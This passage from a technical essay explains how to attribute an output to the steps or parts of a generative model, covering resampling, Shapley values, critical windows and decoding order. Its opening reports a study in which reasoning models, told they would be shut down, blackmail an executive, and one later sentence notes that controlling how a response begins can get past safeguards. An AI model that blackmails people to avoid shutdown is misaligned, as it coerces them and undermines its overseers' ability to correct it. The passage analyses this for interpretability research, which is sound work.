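They applied both measures to a well-known test in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down at 5 pm. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as declarations that survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. These sentences also had less effect than planning sentences. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50 per cent.

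Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are probably rationalisations that don't drive the blackmail, but warn that this is not definitive. The shutdown emails stay in the prompt no matter how many sentences the researchers remove, so the experiment can't show that the threat of shutdown had no influence. Planning sentences also score high partly because of the formula. A model can hardly send a blackmail email without planning it, so most rollouts in which no such plan ever appears will not contain blackmail. Selecting rollouts by what happens later in them mixes the effect of S with the effects of everything else that led to those later events.

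The new formula doesn't solve the problem of backup causes either. In the generator that always adds B, the flag will still appear even if the auditor prevents A from ever returning. The auditor has to block A and B together to uncover the backup cause.

The same study tested inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. These had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. When the researchers sampled enough candidates from the model itself at that point, sentences with a similar meaning had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

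This gives the auditor a reason to draw replacement steps from the model. A handwritten sentence creates a partial object that the model would almost never reach, so the model's behaviour from there is weak evidence about the run in question. The contrast is weaker in the text right after the insertion, though. The model changed its plan after 67 per cent of its own sentences and after 62 to 65 per cent of the others. It ignored 11 per cent of its own sentences and 25 to 28 per cent of the others.

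### Averaging credit over many runs

The study's last experiment estimates process credit for kinds of sentence, with a design that needs much less compute per run. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They changed the candidate's name to suggest a Black or White woman or man but kept the résumé the same. They selected eight prompts on which the model's decision varied and generated 500 responses for each résumé and name. They sampled one rollout from each sentence and sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning. A group's effect is its average process credit, which is the average change in the chance of "yes" when the model writes a sentence from that group.

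One rollout per point is too coarse to measure a step's credit in a single run, since the difference between two yes-or-no outcomes can only be −1, 0 or 1, but averages over many runs can still be precise. If V is near 0.5 and a kind of sentence occurs in 500 independent runs, its average credit has a standard error of about 0.03. An auditor with a fixed budget can therefore either explain one run in detail or learn how a kind of step usually affects the outcome.

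Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly towards "no". Mentions of skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often lowered the candidate's chances as well. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the outcome was already settled when the model wrote it. An analysis based on correlations would have ranked that sentence among the most influential.

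The model also used some kinds of sentence more for Black women and others more for White men. These differences correlated modestly (0.25) with the sentences' effects, in the direction of the bias that earlier research had found. A separate analysis attributed 77.5 per cent of the name's effect to differences in which sentences appeared, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. But this analysis did not use resampling, so it may count sentences that follow from a decision the model had already made. A safer conclusion is that a bias almost never stated in the model's text can show up as a difference in which considerations the text includes.

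### Critical windows

In many runs, most of the credit falls within a short stretch. Researchers use the term "critical window" for a stretch in which the model settles some feature of its output. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a theory of these windows that covers both diffusion and left-to-right models.

The theory starts from an experiment in which the model fills in the erased part of a finished story about a cat. After a small erasure the story will still be about a cat, but after a complete erasure it may be about anything the model writes about. Erasing means cutting words from the end in a left-to-right model, blanking positions in a masked diffusion model, and adding noise in an image model.

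Let S be a small group of outputs, such as cat stories, and L a larger group that contains it, such as all stories about pets. Total variation distance measures how different two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that after a certain amount of erasing

- what remains of S is at most ε away from what remains of L, so that the two are hard to tell apart, and
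- what remains of L is at least 1 − ε² away from what remains of all other outputs, so that those two are easy to tell apart.

Then, if the model completes the remains of outputs from S, the results are close to a random draw from L, at a distance of at most ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2), where W is the probability of outputs outside L divided by that of outputs inside it. The first condition works because completing two sets of remains can't make them easier to tell apart. The second works because when remains rarely come from outputs outside L, the model usually completes them into outputs in L.

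The critical window lies between a smaller amount of erasing, which leaves enough to identify S, and a larger amount, which leaves only enough to identify L. Generation reverses the erasing, so the model settles on S as it passes through this interval. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the interval is short, or even that two such amounts exist, so Li and colleagues work out particular cases.

One case is a masked diffusion model that produces either of two texts, each half the time, and reveals positions in random order. The width of the window depends on d, the number of positions at which the texts differ. With ε at 0.1, the formulas place the window between 0.1 and 4.5 per cent of positions revealed if d is 100. If d is 1, the window covers most of the process, from 10 to 99 per cent.

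Let the score be 1 for the first text and 0 for the second. In a run that produces the first text, V stays at 0.50 until the model reveals one of the differing positions, then jumps to 1, so that step receives all the credit. With 100 differing positions, the jump nearly always comes early, so its timing is a stable feature of the model, but the position that receives the credit changes from run to run.

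In a left-to-right model, the window lies where the possible outputs begin to differ. A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ in their first few words, which may explain why people can get past a model's safeguards by controlling how its response begins. Li and colleagues also show that a designer who chooses the order of erasing can make a model settle the values in any order. The point at which a feature becomes fixed therefore depends on the generator and need not reflect any hierarchy in the data. Their theory assumes that erasing follows a rule that ignores the content, so it doesn't directly cover masked diffusion models whose order depends on their own predictions. For those models, the auditor should start rollouts from the saved partial objects, not from randomly blanked copies of the result.

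Li and colleagues looked for critical windows in three left-to-right models, using 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. They cut each response at a series of points and sampled 100 completions from each. They counted a critical window whenever the chance of getting the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between one cut and the next. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2 per cent from Phi-3 and 16.6 per cent from Qwen-2.5-7B. Responses with a window were correct less often than the others, by 41, 36 and 46 percentage points respectively.

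The difficulty of the questions alone could produce both the windows and the wrong answers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that windows cause errors. V can rise by more than 0.5 only if it starts below 0.5, which means that the model was initially unlikely to give that answer. On an easy question, V starts too high for a window to occur.

Some influences are spread across many steps rather than concentrated in a window. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, then copied longer and longer opening portions of each into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the portion got longer, with no single sentence causing most of the increase.

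An auditor can save many rollouts by first estimating V at about ten points in a long run, then at every step only in the intervals where V changed. For a run of 300 steps with one critical window, this takes about 40 sets of rollouts instead of 300. This method will miss a rise and a fall that cancel out between two neighboring points. If V climbs by a similar amount in every interval, the auditor should report the climb and not look for one step to blame.

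## Computing credit for the finished object

An auditor can calculate object credit without a log of the run, using only the finished object, the checker, a list of parts, and a rule for scoring the object when some parts are missing.

### The procedure

1. List the parts. They might be the fragments of a molecule, or the words, phrases or sentences of a text. Draw up the list from the object, without looking at which step added what.
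2. Choose how to score partial objects, normally with the as-is score.
3. Score every subset of the parts, from the empty object to the complete one.
4. Average what each part adds, equally over all orders. This gives its Shapley value.
5. Report how the parts interact.
6. Only then, if the client asks about steps, pass each part's share to the step that fixed it.

For part i of n parts, the average in step 4 is

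share of i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With three parts, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one part and 1/3 when S has two.

### The score matters as much as the averaging

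Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs. They write that the rule for scoring subsets is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. The object with parts A and B shows why:

| Score of a partial object | A first | B first | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-is | A 0, B 1 | A 1, B 0 | 0.50 each |
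| Expected score | A 0.72, B 0.10 | A 0.10, B 0.72 | 0.41 each |
| Missing parts copied from a random output | A 0.02, B 0.80 | A 0.80, B 0.02 | 0.41 each |

With A first, switching from the as-is score to the expected score raises A's credit from 0 to 0.72. Reversing the order under the expected score changes A's credit less, by 0.62.

The Shapley values differ because the two scores use different baselines. The as-is shares add up to 1, the difference between this object and an empty one. The expected-score shares add up to 0.82, the difference between this object and the generator's average output. Equal averaging removes the effect of the order but not that of the generator, as seen earlier with the generator whose parts are independent.

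Only a score computed without the generator describes the object alone. Sarpong and Commey call the score in the last row of the table the marginal value. It meets this condition if the auditor copies the missing parts from a fixed outside collection, such as a public database of molecules, and not from the generator's outputs. The shares then depend on that collection, so the auditor has to name it in the report.

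The expected score can credit a part that the checker ignores, as the observational values of Chen and colleagues did with body mass index. Suppose the generator adds a harmless part C exactly when it includes both A and B. Seeing C then makes the flag certain, and the Shapley values of the expected score are 0.31 for C and 0.26 each for A and B. C has the largest share, but removing it would leave the flag in place. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the marginal value always gives an ignored input zero, while the expected score (there called conditional) may not. The as-is score also gives C zero.

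*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a "catch-22" because the alternative is to score unrealistic inputs. Object credit rules out using the generator's expected score, so the auditor has to deal with unrealistic inputs.

### Why the shares need interactions beside them

The interaction of two parts is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

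interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

If an object has only two parts, each part's Shapley value equals its effect alone plus half the interaction. Under the as-is score, A has no effect alone and the interaction is 1, so its share is 0.50. Under the checker that flags an object with either part, A's effect alone is 1 and the interaction is −1, so its share is again 0.50. The shares are the same even though the chemist can clear the object by removing either part in the first case and has to remove both in the second.

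The scoring rule also affects the interaction between A and B. It is −0.62 under the expected score, because either part alone already makes the other likely, and +0.78 when missing parts come from random outputs. Yet both rules give A and B a credit of 0.41 each. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) describes Shapley values as a way to project the joint effects of several parts onto single parts, and this projection loses the difference in interaction.

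With more than two parts, the interaction between a pair depends on which other parts are present. A practical choice is to report it with all the other parts present, which answers the chemist's question about removing two parts at once. Ten parts have 45 pairs, and the auditor has already scored every subset needed for these calculations.

### Partial objects that make no sense

Half a molecule is usually not a valid molecule, and a text missing a third of its words is usually ungrammatical. The output of a checker trained on complete objects may reflect this damage rather than which part is missing.

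Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, applies the procedure to models that predict solubility, mutagenicity and antiviral potency. The software cuts each molecule into fragments, usually fewer than ten, at bonds where a chemist might join them. For a model that reads molecular graphs, it deletes the atoms of the missing fragments but leaves the descriptions of the remaining atoms unchanged. The description of an atom at a cut may therefore still reflect a deleted neighbour, and the remaining fragments may not be connected. Roth says these inputs represent subsets of the original graph and should not be read as valid molecules.

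To test how much the baseline matters, Roth changed the solubility score of the empty molecule from −1.06 to 0. The old and new shares had a correlation of 0.98. A high correlation was almost guaranteed, because the empty molecule's score enters each share only once, with weight 1/n. Changing it shifts the share of every fragment in a molecule by the same amount, about 0.21 if there are five, so their ranking can't change. The test didn't cover the scores of the other partial molecules, where errors are more likely to matter.

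Replacing fragments is a better check because it produces complete molecules. In one molecule that the model gave a 0.94 probability of being mutagenic, one fragment had a share of 5.8 (in log-odds) and another 0.6. When Roth replaced the high-scoring fragment with various others, the model classed 92 per cent of the resulting molecules as non-mutagenic. When Roth replaced the low-scoring one, the model still classed 81 per cent as mutagenic. At least in this example, the shares predicted how the model would classify whole molecules. They are not evidence about real toxicity, since the same model classified the modified molecules.

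Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, build replacement into the score itself. They tested it on pairs of molecules that share a substructure but differ in predicted solubility. If masking fully hid the parts that differ, the two predictions would be identical. For pairs that differ in a fragment with one attachment point, the average difference between predictions was 2.81 without masking. Setting the features of the hidden atoms to zero reduced it only to 2.08, so the predictions still depended heavily on those atoms. Replacing the hidden atoms with fragments from a chemical database reduced it to 1.68. But this replacement worked for only 88 per cent of the pairs, and for 53 per cent when the fragment had several attachment points, so the averages cover somewhat different molecules.

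The replacements in this method come from a generator. If the auditor fills the gaps with the audited generator, the shares depend on that generator, which is the same problem the expected score has. The auditor avoids this problem by using the same outside source of fragments for every object.

Another remedy, for molecules that fall into separate pieces, is the Myerson value, which *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) and *GStarX* (2022) both discuss. It scores each connected piece separately, adds the scores, and then takes the Shapley value. This assumes that separate pieces don't interact. Suppose A and B sit at opposite ends of a linker C, and the checker flags a molecule only if it contains both A and B. The ordinary as-is Shapley values for A, B and C are 0.50, 0.50 and 0. The Myerson value gives each part 1/3, because A and B no longer count as together once C is gone. That is reasonable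 if the hazard requires A and B to be joined, but wrong if the checker would also flag a mixture of the two.

For text, the checker is often a reward model, which scores responses the way people would. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete texts may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones, though it need not. On 50 prompts, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found that the correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. These partial texts were all beginnings, which read normally up to the point where they stop. Object credit also needs scores for texts with holes in the middle, and the correlations are little evidence of how well a reward model scores those.

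A developer can also train the reward model on partial texts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* labels each beginning by whether people preferred the full text, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains for consistency between partial and complete scores. This helps with guiding generation but is risky for object credit, because a model trained to score a beginning by how the text turned out estimates the expected score over possible endings.

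### Partial objects that the generator never forms

Some auditors will still want Shapley values of the expected score, for instance to describe which parts of a generator's output are associated with flags. Computing these values requires the expected score when only B is known. The A-first generator never reaches that state, so a rollout can't start there.

They can instead sample finished objects and keep those that contain B. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 2,000 would contain B and 1,800 of these would have a flag, which gives 0.90. This fails when the parts are rare. If the part is a particular sentence, probably no other output contains it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the required distribution is typically unknown, so one has to approximate it for each subset. A masked diffusion model can start from any set of filled positions,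 but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model's predictions from there. The as-is score avoids this difficulty because the checker can evaluate inputs that the generator could not have produced.

### Keeping the cost down

An object with n parts has 2^n subsets, so ten parts give 1,024 subsets and twenty give 1,048,576. Roth excluded 13 molecules from the mutagenicity data because they had more than 16 fragments; a molecule with 16 fragments has 65,536 subsets. Estimating the expected score requires more computation, since 50 rollouts for each subset of ten parts add up to 51,200 rollouts.

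Sampling reduces the number of scores needed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the Shapley value as the average amount a part adds when the parts are added one at a time in random order. Averaging over many sampled orders therefore approximates the exact value. For twenty parts, 100 orders need at most 1,902 scores instead of more than a million. In the A-and-B example, A adds either 0 or 1 under the as-is score, so 100 orders give its share a standard error of 0.05. The shares from each order add up to the right total, so a correct total doesn't show that the auditor has sampled enough.

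If the score is random, as with rollouts or a language model judge, the auditor should save each subset's score and reuse it. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the conditions behind the Shapley value can fail when scores change between draws. For example, if the complete object scores 1 in one order and 0.8 in the next, the shares no longer add up to a single total. Saving the scores makes them consistent but does not remove rollout error.

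Reducing the number of parts avoids many evaluations. *Predicting Toxicity toward Nitrifiers by Attention-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks and Transfer Learning* calculates the share of a chemical group by considering only atoms within four bonds of it, so it misses any interaction with atoms further away.

### From parts back to steps

If each step sets one part and no later step changes it, mapping credit from parts to steps is trivial. The step that added A gets 0.50 in both the A-first and the B-first generator. Real generators often don't meet these conditions.

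One step may determine several parts. Suppose an object is flagged only if it contains A, B and C, so each part has a share of 1/3, and a generator adds A and B in one step and C in another. Adding the shares gives the steps 2/3 and 1/3. If the auditor had treated the steps as the parts, each step would have received 1/2. Those halves depend on how this generator grouped the parts into steps, so they are not object credit. This is why the auditor lists the parts before looking at the steps.

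A later step may also overwrite an earlier one. If a masked diffusion model writes "safe", masks the word again and then writes "unsafe", that word's share of the credit goes to the step that wrote "unsafe". The step that wrote "safe" gets no credit because none of its output remains in the final text. It may still have influenced words the model wrote between the two steps, but only process credit can show that.

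Sometimes several steps create a part together. SynFlowNet is a GFlowNet that builds molecules by simulating reactions between purchasable ingredients. When an acid reacts with an amine, they lose water and form an amide group, which contains atoms from both ingredients and exists only because of the reaction. The group can have a share of the molecule's toxicity, but that share can't be assigned to any single step. The auditor should report it for the steps jointly or leave it assigned to the part.

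### SCAR: object credit as a training signal

Developers often train language models with a reward model that scores only the finished response, which gives little information about which words contributed to the score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among pieces of the response by Shapley value and uses the shares as rewards during training.

The pieces are tokens, phrases or sentences, depending on the length of the response. To score a subset, SCAR keeps its pieces in their original places, fills the other positions with blanks, and runs the reward model. This preserves the order of the words on the page, not the order of construction. To save computation, SCAR uses Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that groups the pieces and, when scoring a piece, treats every other group as entirely present or entirely absent. The number of evaluations then grows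 quadratically with the number of pieces. The model receives each piece's share at the step that completes the piece.

In one film review, the word "moving" received a share of 4.0 and "disturbing" received −0.5. These shares are object credit because they depend on the text and the reward model. A word's share depends partly on words written after it, so it can't describe how the expected reward changed when the generator wrote that word. Cao and colleagues say that the ideal score would be the expected reward with the missing pieces resampled from the generator. The shares would then depend on the generator too, and would no longer be object credit in the strict sense.

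SCAR reached higher average rewards than two simpler schemes:

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Reward split evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR's advantage was smaller when other language models judged quality. They rated its summaries above those from ordinary training 61.2 per cent of the time, and its responses to instructions 56.3 per cent of the time. On summaries, using phrases instead of tokens reduced the compute for 1,000 training steps from 48 to 7 GPU hours with similar rewards, though each was run only once.

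Cao and colleagues also prove that SCAR leaves the best possible model unchanged. The proof assumes only that the shares add up to the original reward, so it applies equally to the even split and can't show that the Shapley shares are the right ones. SCAR's advantage over the even split is better evidence that its shares carry useful information, but shares can be useful for training without correctly explaining how the text came about. SCAR also depends on a reward model that can score incomplete texts. If a checker looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem, the as-is score gives the answer all the credit and the reasoning none, which accurately reflects how the checker works but doesn't help teach the model to reason.

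### SynFlowNet: findings about the molecule and about the policy

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (Varshini, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) studies a SynFlowNet trained to produce molecules with a high QED, a standard measure of how closely a molecule resembles a drug. None of the paper's methods computes step credit.

Their saliency maps concern the policy, the rule by which the model chooses its next action. The maps show which atoms most affect the probability that the model will stop building. The researchers chose this decision because the whole molecule is present at that point, and they acknowledge that this leaves out all the earlier decisions. A highlighted atom therefore affects the decision to stop, but it may not have raised the molecule's QED. The conference abstract of *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* describes a related test of the policy that masks chemical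 groups and measures how the probabilities of the model's actions shift.

For the counterfactual edits, the researchers made small chemical changes to the groups that the saliency maps highlighted, such as replacing chlorine with bromine, and recalculated QED with standard software. The generator plays no part in that calculation, so the same molecule from any source would give the same result. The original version of the study reported that modifying the most salient groups changed QED the most, which would connect the policy with the molecule. A later revision calls the effects small and leaves the comparison with randomly chosen groups to future work. The researchers also reported only the best edit for each group, which makes any group look more promising than a typical edit would.

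The probes revealed little about what the policy had learned. A probe is a small model that tries to predict a property from the network's internal activations. In the first version, the researchers interpreted the probes' success as a sign that SynFlowNet represents chemistry in an interpretable way. For the revision, they ran the same probes on the same 32,054 molecules with an untrained network of the same architecture. The probes explained 58.6 per cent of the variation in QED with the trained network and 58.1 per cent with the untrained one. Training improved the result by no more than 3.6 percentage points for any property. The control used only one random initialisation, but with gaps this small, another is unlikely to change the conclusion. The information the probes used was already available from the molecular graph and the way the network processes it. An auditor who cited the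 probes to explain why SynFlowNet builds the molecules it does would be crediting the policy with information that is also present in an untrained network.

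## Telling a real order effect from an error

An auditor can test both process credit and object credit. Suppose a method gives part A a credit of 0.72 on Monday and 0.10 on Tuesday. Someone could defend it by saying that it explains the process and that processes differ, which would excuse any unstable method if nobody could test it. But process credit implies something about how often this model will produce a flag from a given partial object, so the auditor can run the model from that partial object and check. For object credit, the auditor can rebuild the same object in another way and see whether the shares change.

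### Testing a process claim

Take the claim that including A raised the A-first generator's chance of a flag from 18 to 90 per cent.

1. Before running anything, write down the step, the expected scores before and after it, and the model's probability of taking it (here 0.20).
2. Stop the run just before the step and sample new completions. About 18 per cent should end in a flag.
3. Stop the run just after the step and do the same. About 90 per cent should end in a flag.
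4. Change the step. Go back to the point before it, sample until the model chooses something else, and let it finish. The claim implies a flag in (0.18 − 0.20 × 0.90) / 0.80 = 0 per cent of these runs.
5. Compare the results with the predictions, allowing for sampling error.

With 200 completions at each point, the standard errors in steps 2 and 3 are 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points, so rates of 20 and 88 per cent would pass. An auditor who lists the parts alphabetically and makes the same claim about the B-first generator would fail. In a flagged run of that generator, B is already in place when the model decides on A, so stopping just before A gives a flag in about 90 per cent of completions instead of 18. The method that gave different credits on Monday and Tuesday also fails. If the model and the run are the same on both days, the expected scores are too, so at most one of the two credits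 can be right.

If the auditor calculated the credits from rollouts, this test mostly repeats that calculation with new samples. It can reveal noise, a wrong log or wrong decoding settings, but it can't show that V was the right thing to measure. The test is more informative when the credits came from a shortcut, such as attention patterns or a judge who reads the transcript.

The auditor can also test the reason given for a credit. If A's credit is high because B usually follows, B should appear more often in completions that keep A than in completions that choose again. In the example, the rates are 90 and 20 per cent. Bogdan and colleagues calculate this difference for pairs of sentences, counting a sentence as present if the rollout contains one with a similarity above 0.8. They warn that comparisons become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacement sentences differ in meaning from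 the original. This affects step 4 whenever the model nearly always takes the step. In the example, the auditor needs about 1,000 attempts to get 100 runs without B after A.

Replacement steps should come from the model, since Macar and colleagues found that edits from other sources had small and unstable effects. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a quicker test. It adds small random amounts to the numbers in a reasoning step, prompts the model to answer at once, and checks whether the answer changes. Like the forced answers discussed earlier, the test does not measure process credit.

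### Testing an object claim

1. Calculate the shares without access to the construction log.
2. Obtain the same object by another route. A masked diffusion model can fill in the same tokens in a different order, and a chemist can assemble the same molecule from different fragments. If possible, use a different generator as well.
3. Recalculate the shares with the same checker, list of parts and treatment of missing parts.
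4. Compare the two sets of shares. Any difference beyond sampling error is a failure.
5. Remove or replace some parts and check that the object's score changes as the shares and interactions imply.

The generators from the earlier examples show why one alternative order is not enough. Each cell gives the credits of A and B:

| Method | A first | B first | Independent parts, A first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
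| Credit in the model's own order | 0.72, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.72 | 0.05, 0.90 | Fails |
| Shapley value of the expected score | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.275, 0.675 | Fails with the last generator |
| Shapley value of the as-is score | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | Passes |

The as-is score should pass because its definition does not involve the generator. A failure therefore suggests that the calculation used information about the construction. The auditor may have copied the list of parts from the list of steps, or filled gaps with the audited generator. The error could also be in the checker. If it takes molecules as strings of characters, it may score the same molecule differently when the string starts from another atom.

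Step 5 is there because a useless method can pass the other four. For example, a method that gives every part an equal share, even parts the checker ignores, produces the same shares for every construction order.

### Three sources of order dependence

When credits differ between two orders, the auditor has three possible explanations to consider, and more than one may apply:

- **A different path.** The model produces the same outputs in both orders, and the same total credit divides differently among the steps. This is a real order effect.
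- **Different outputs.** The model's predictions disagree across orders, or its decoding rule makes the outputs depend on the order.
- **Sampling noise.** The auditor used too few rollouts, and the credits would also differ if the auditor repeated the calculation with one order.

Noise is the easiest error to check for. With 50 rollouts at each point, A's credit differs by 0.62 between the A-first and B-first generators, with a standard error of 0.08. That difference is more than seven standard errors, too large to plausibly be noise. If a second set of rollouts in the same order changes the credits as much as reversing the order does, the auditor has no evidence of an order effect. To tell whether the credits changed because the generator took a different path or because it produces different outputs, the auditor needs to know when a change of order should leave the outputs unchanged.

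### When every order gives the same outputs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, published in February 2026, state the ideal case. If a model knows the exact conditional probability of every part given any others, and samples one part at a time, its outputs have the same distribution in every order. The reason is the chain rule of probability. For an object with parts x₁ to x_T and any order π,

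p(x) = p(x_π(1)) × p(x_π(2) | x_π(1)) × … × p(x_π(T) | all earlier parts)

Each factor after the first is the joint probability of the parts fixed so far, divided by the joint probability of those parts without the newest one. When we multiply the factors, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the complete object. That probability doesn't depend on the order π, so every order gives the same product. The intermediate factors and expected scores do depend on π, so different orders can still divide the credit differently among the steps.

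This works as long as the model's predictions are consistent with one another, as they are when they all come from a single joint distribution, even if they are wrong about the world. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, points out that the natural direction of language therefore doesn't by itself make a model's predictions depend on order. Inconsistencies come from causes such as limited capacity and combinations of blanks that the model rarely saw in training.

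The model also has to choose each position before it draws the token, and draw the token with the predicted probability. Greedy decoding breaks the last condition because it always takes the most probable option. Suppose a model's predictions agree perfectly and give probability 0.30 to both parts, 0.25 to A alone, 0.05 to B alone and 0.40 to neither. If it decodes greedily and decides on A first, it includes A (probability 0.55) and then B (0.30 / 0.55 = 0.545). If it decides on B first, it leaves out B (0.65) and then A (0.40 / 0.65 = 0.615). The order alone therefore determines whether it produces both parts or neither.

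A low temperature has a similar but milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The same model then produces both parts 35 per cent of the time when A comes first and 22 per cent when B comes first.

### How real decoders depart from this

In practice, one masked diffusion model can have many output distributions. *DUEL* (2026) describes such a model as a family of distributions over text, one per rule for choosing which positions to fill.

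In *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) ran the same models under different decoding rules, filling one position at a time. One problem was to find the total cost of three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. When the model filled in its most confident positions first, it wrote some results before the numbers they depended on. It rounded two products down to 49 and 67 and gave a total of $242. When it had to write the numbers in each calculation before the result, it gave the correct total of $243.

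Neither order was always better. On grade-school arithmetic, LLaDA-8B answered 77.0 per cent of problems correctly when it generated text from left to right and 63.8 per cent when it filled in its most confident positions first. (The second figure includes a fix that stops the model from ending its text too early.) On Sudoku, left-to-right order gave 21.7 per cent of cells correct and confidence order gave 39.6 per cent. These results show that order affects what a deployed model produces, but they don't prove that its predictions disagree with one another, because LLaDA used greedy decoding, which can give different outputs in different orders even when the predictions agree.

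Filling several positions at once also causes departures. Zhang and colleagues isolated this effect with an artificial source of binary strings whose probabilities they knew exactly, so there was no model error. Each block had eight bits, one of which almost always recorded whether the sum of the other seven was odd or even. When they sampled all eight bits independently, each with its correct probability, nearly half the blocks were practically impossible under the true distribution. The recording bit can't depend on the other seven if the software draws it at the same time, so it is wrong about half the time.

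They also had LLaDA add ten-digit numbers, filling positions in parallel. Across four settings, accuracy was 69 to 84 per cent when it worked from left to right and 87 to 94 per cent when it worked from right to left, the direction in which carries move. Filling in the most confident positions first gave 89 to 99 per cent. This is good evidence that order matters in a working decoder, but it doesn't separate errors in the predictions from errors due to parallel sampling.

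The decoding rule can change the outputs even with one position per step, as low-confidence remasking did in the earlier example. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* compares that rule, which draws all its candidate tokens before choosing a position, with a position-first rule, which selects the position with the most probable top token and then draws a token there. On arithmetic problems at a temperature of 1.2, LLaDA's sampled token differed from its top token in 36 to 38 per cent of cases under the position-first rule and in about 1 per cent under low-confidence remasking. Researchers call both rules "confidence-based decoding", so a run cannot be repeated from a log that records only this name.

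### Comparing the sums of credits

An auditor can detect many differences in outputs between orders by adding up the credits for the same finished object. The credits sum to f(x) − V(empty), and f(x) is the same in every order, so the sums can differ only if V(empty) differs.

Suppose a model behaves as before when it settles A first. When it settles B first, it still includes B with probability 0.20 but then adds A only 60 per cent of the time instead of 90. In that order it produces both parts with probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, so V(empty) is 0.12. Including B raises the expected score to 0.60, so that step gets 0.48 credit, and adding A gets the remaining 0.40.

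| | A first | B first, predictions agree | B first, predictions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(empty) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Credit of A | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Credit of B | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The middle column helps separate the two effects. Changing the order alone would reduce A's credit from 0.72 to 0.10, and the disagreement then raises it to 0.40. For B, the same two changes raise the credit from 0.10 to 0.72 and then reduce it to 0.48. An auditor who saw only the outer columns would underestimate how much the order matters when the outputs stay the same.

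The credits in the last column are still correct process credits for the model when it settles B first. They would pass the stopping test, because 60 per cent of its completions after B end in a flag. It would be a mistake to present the difference between 0.72 and 0.40 as the result of dividing the same total in two ways.

Estimating V(empty) requires only complete runs from the beginning. With N runs in each order, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of

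√[(0.18 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.88) / N] = √(0.2532 / N)

With 50 runs per order, the standard error is 0.07, too large to detect a difference of 0.06. About 630 runs per order reduce it to 0.02, so a difference of 0.06 is three standard errors. If the auditor finds no difference with that many runs, a true difference of up to about 0.04 could still exist.

The credits can have the same sum in both orders even when the outputs differ. Suppose the model, run with B first, includes B with probability 0.30 and then A with probability 0.60. V(empty) is 0.18, and the credits, 0.42 and 0.40, add up to 0.82. But the model produces B alone in 12 per cent of its outputs, compared with 2 per cent when A comes first. The auditor should therefore also compare how often each combination of parts appears, including combinations that never cause a flag.

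A more direct check uses the probabilities that the model assigns. For two open positions i and j and a choice a and b for them, Kim calculates

C = ln[p(a) × p(b | a)] − ln[p(b) × p(a | b)]

where every probability is also conditional on the parts already in place. The first term is the log probability of the pair if the model fills i first, and the second is its log probability if it fills j first. In the example with sums of 0.82 and 0.88, C for including both parts is ln(0.18 / 0.12) = 0.41. In the example with equal sums, C for both parts is zero, but for B without A it is ln(0.02 / 0.12) = −1.79. The two orders agree on the pair only if C is zero for every combination of choices, so checking only the object that the model happened to produce can miss a disagreement.

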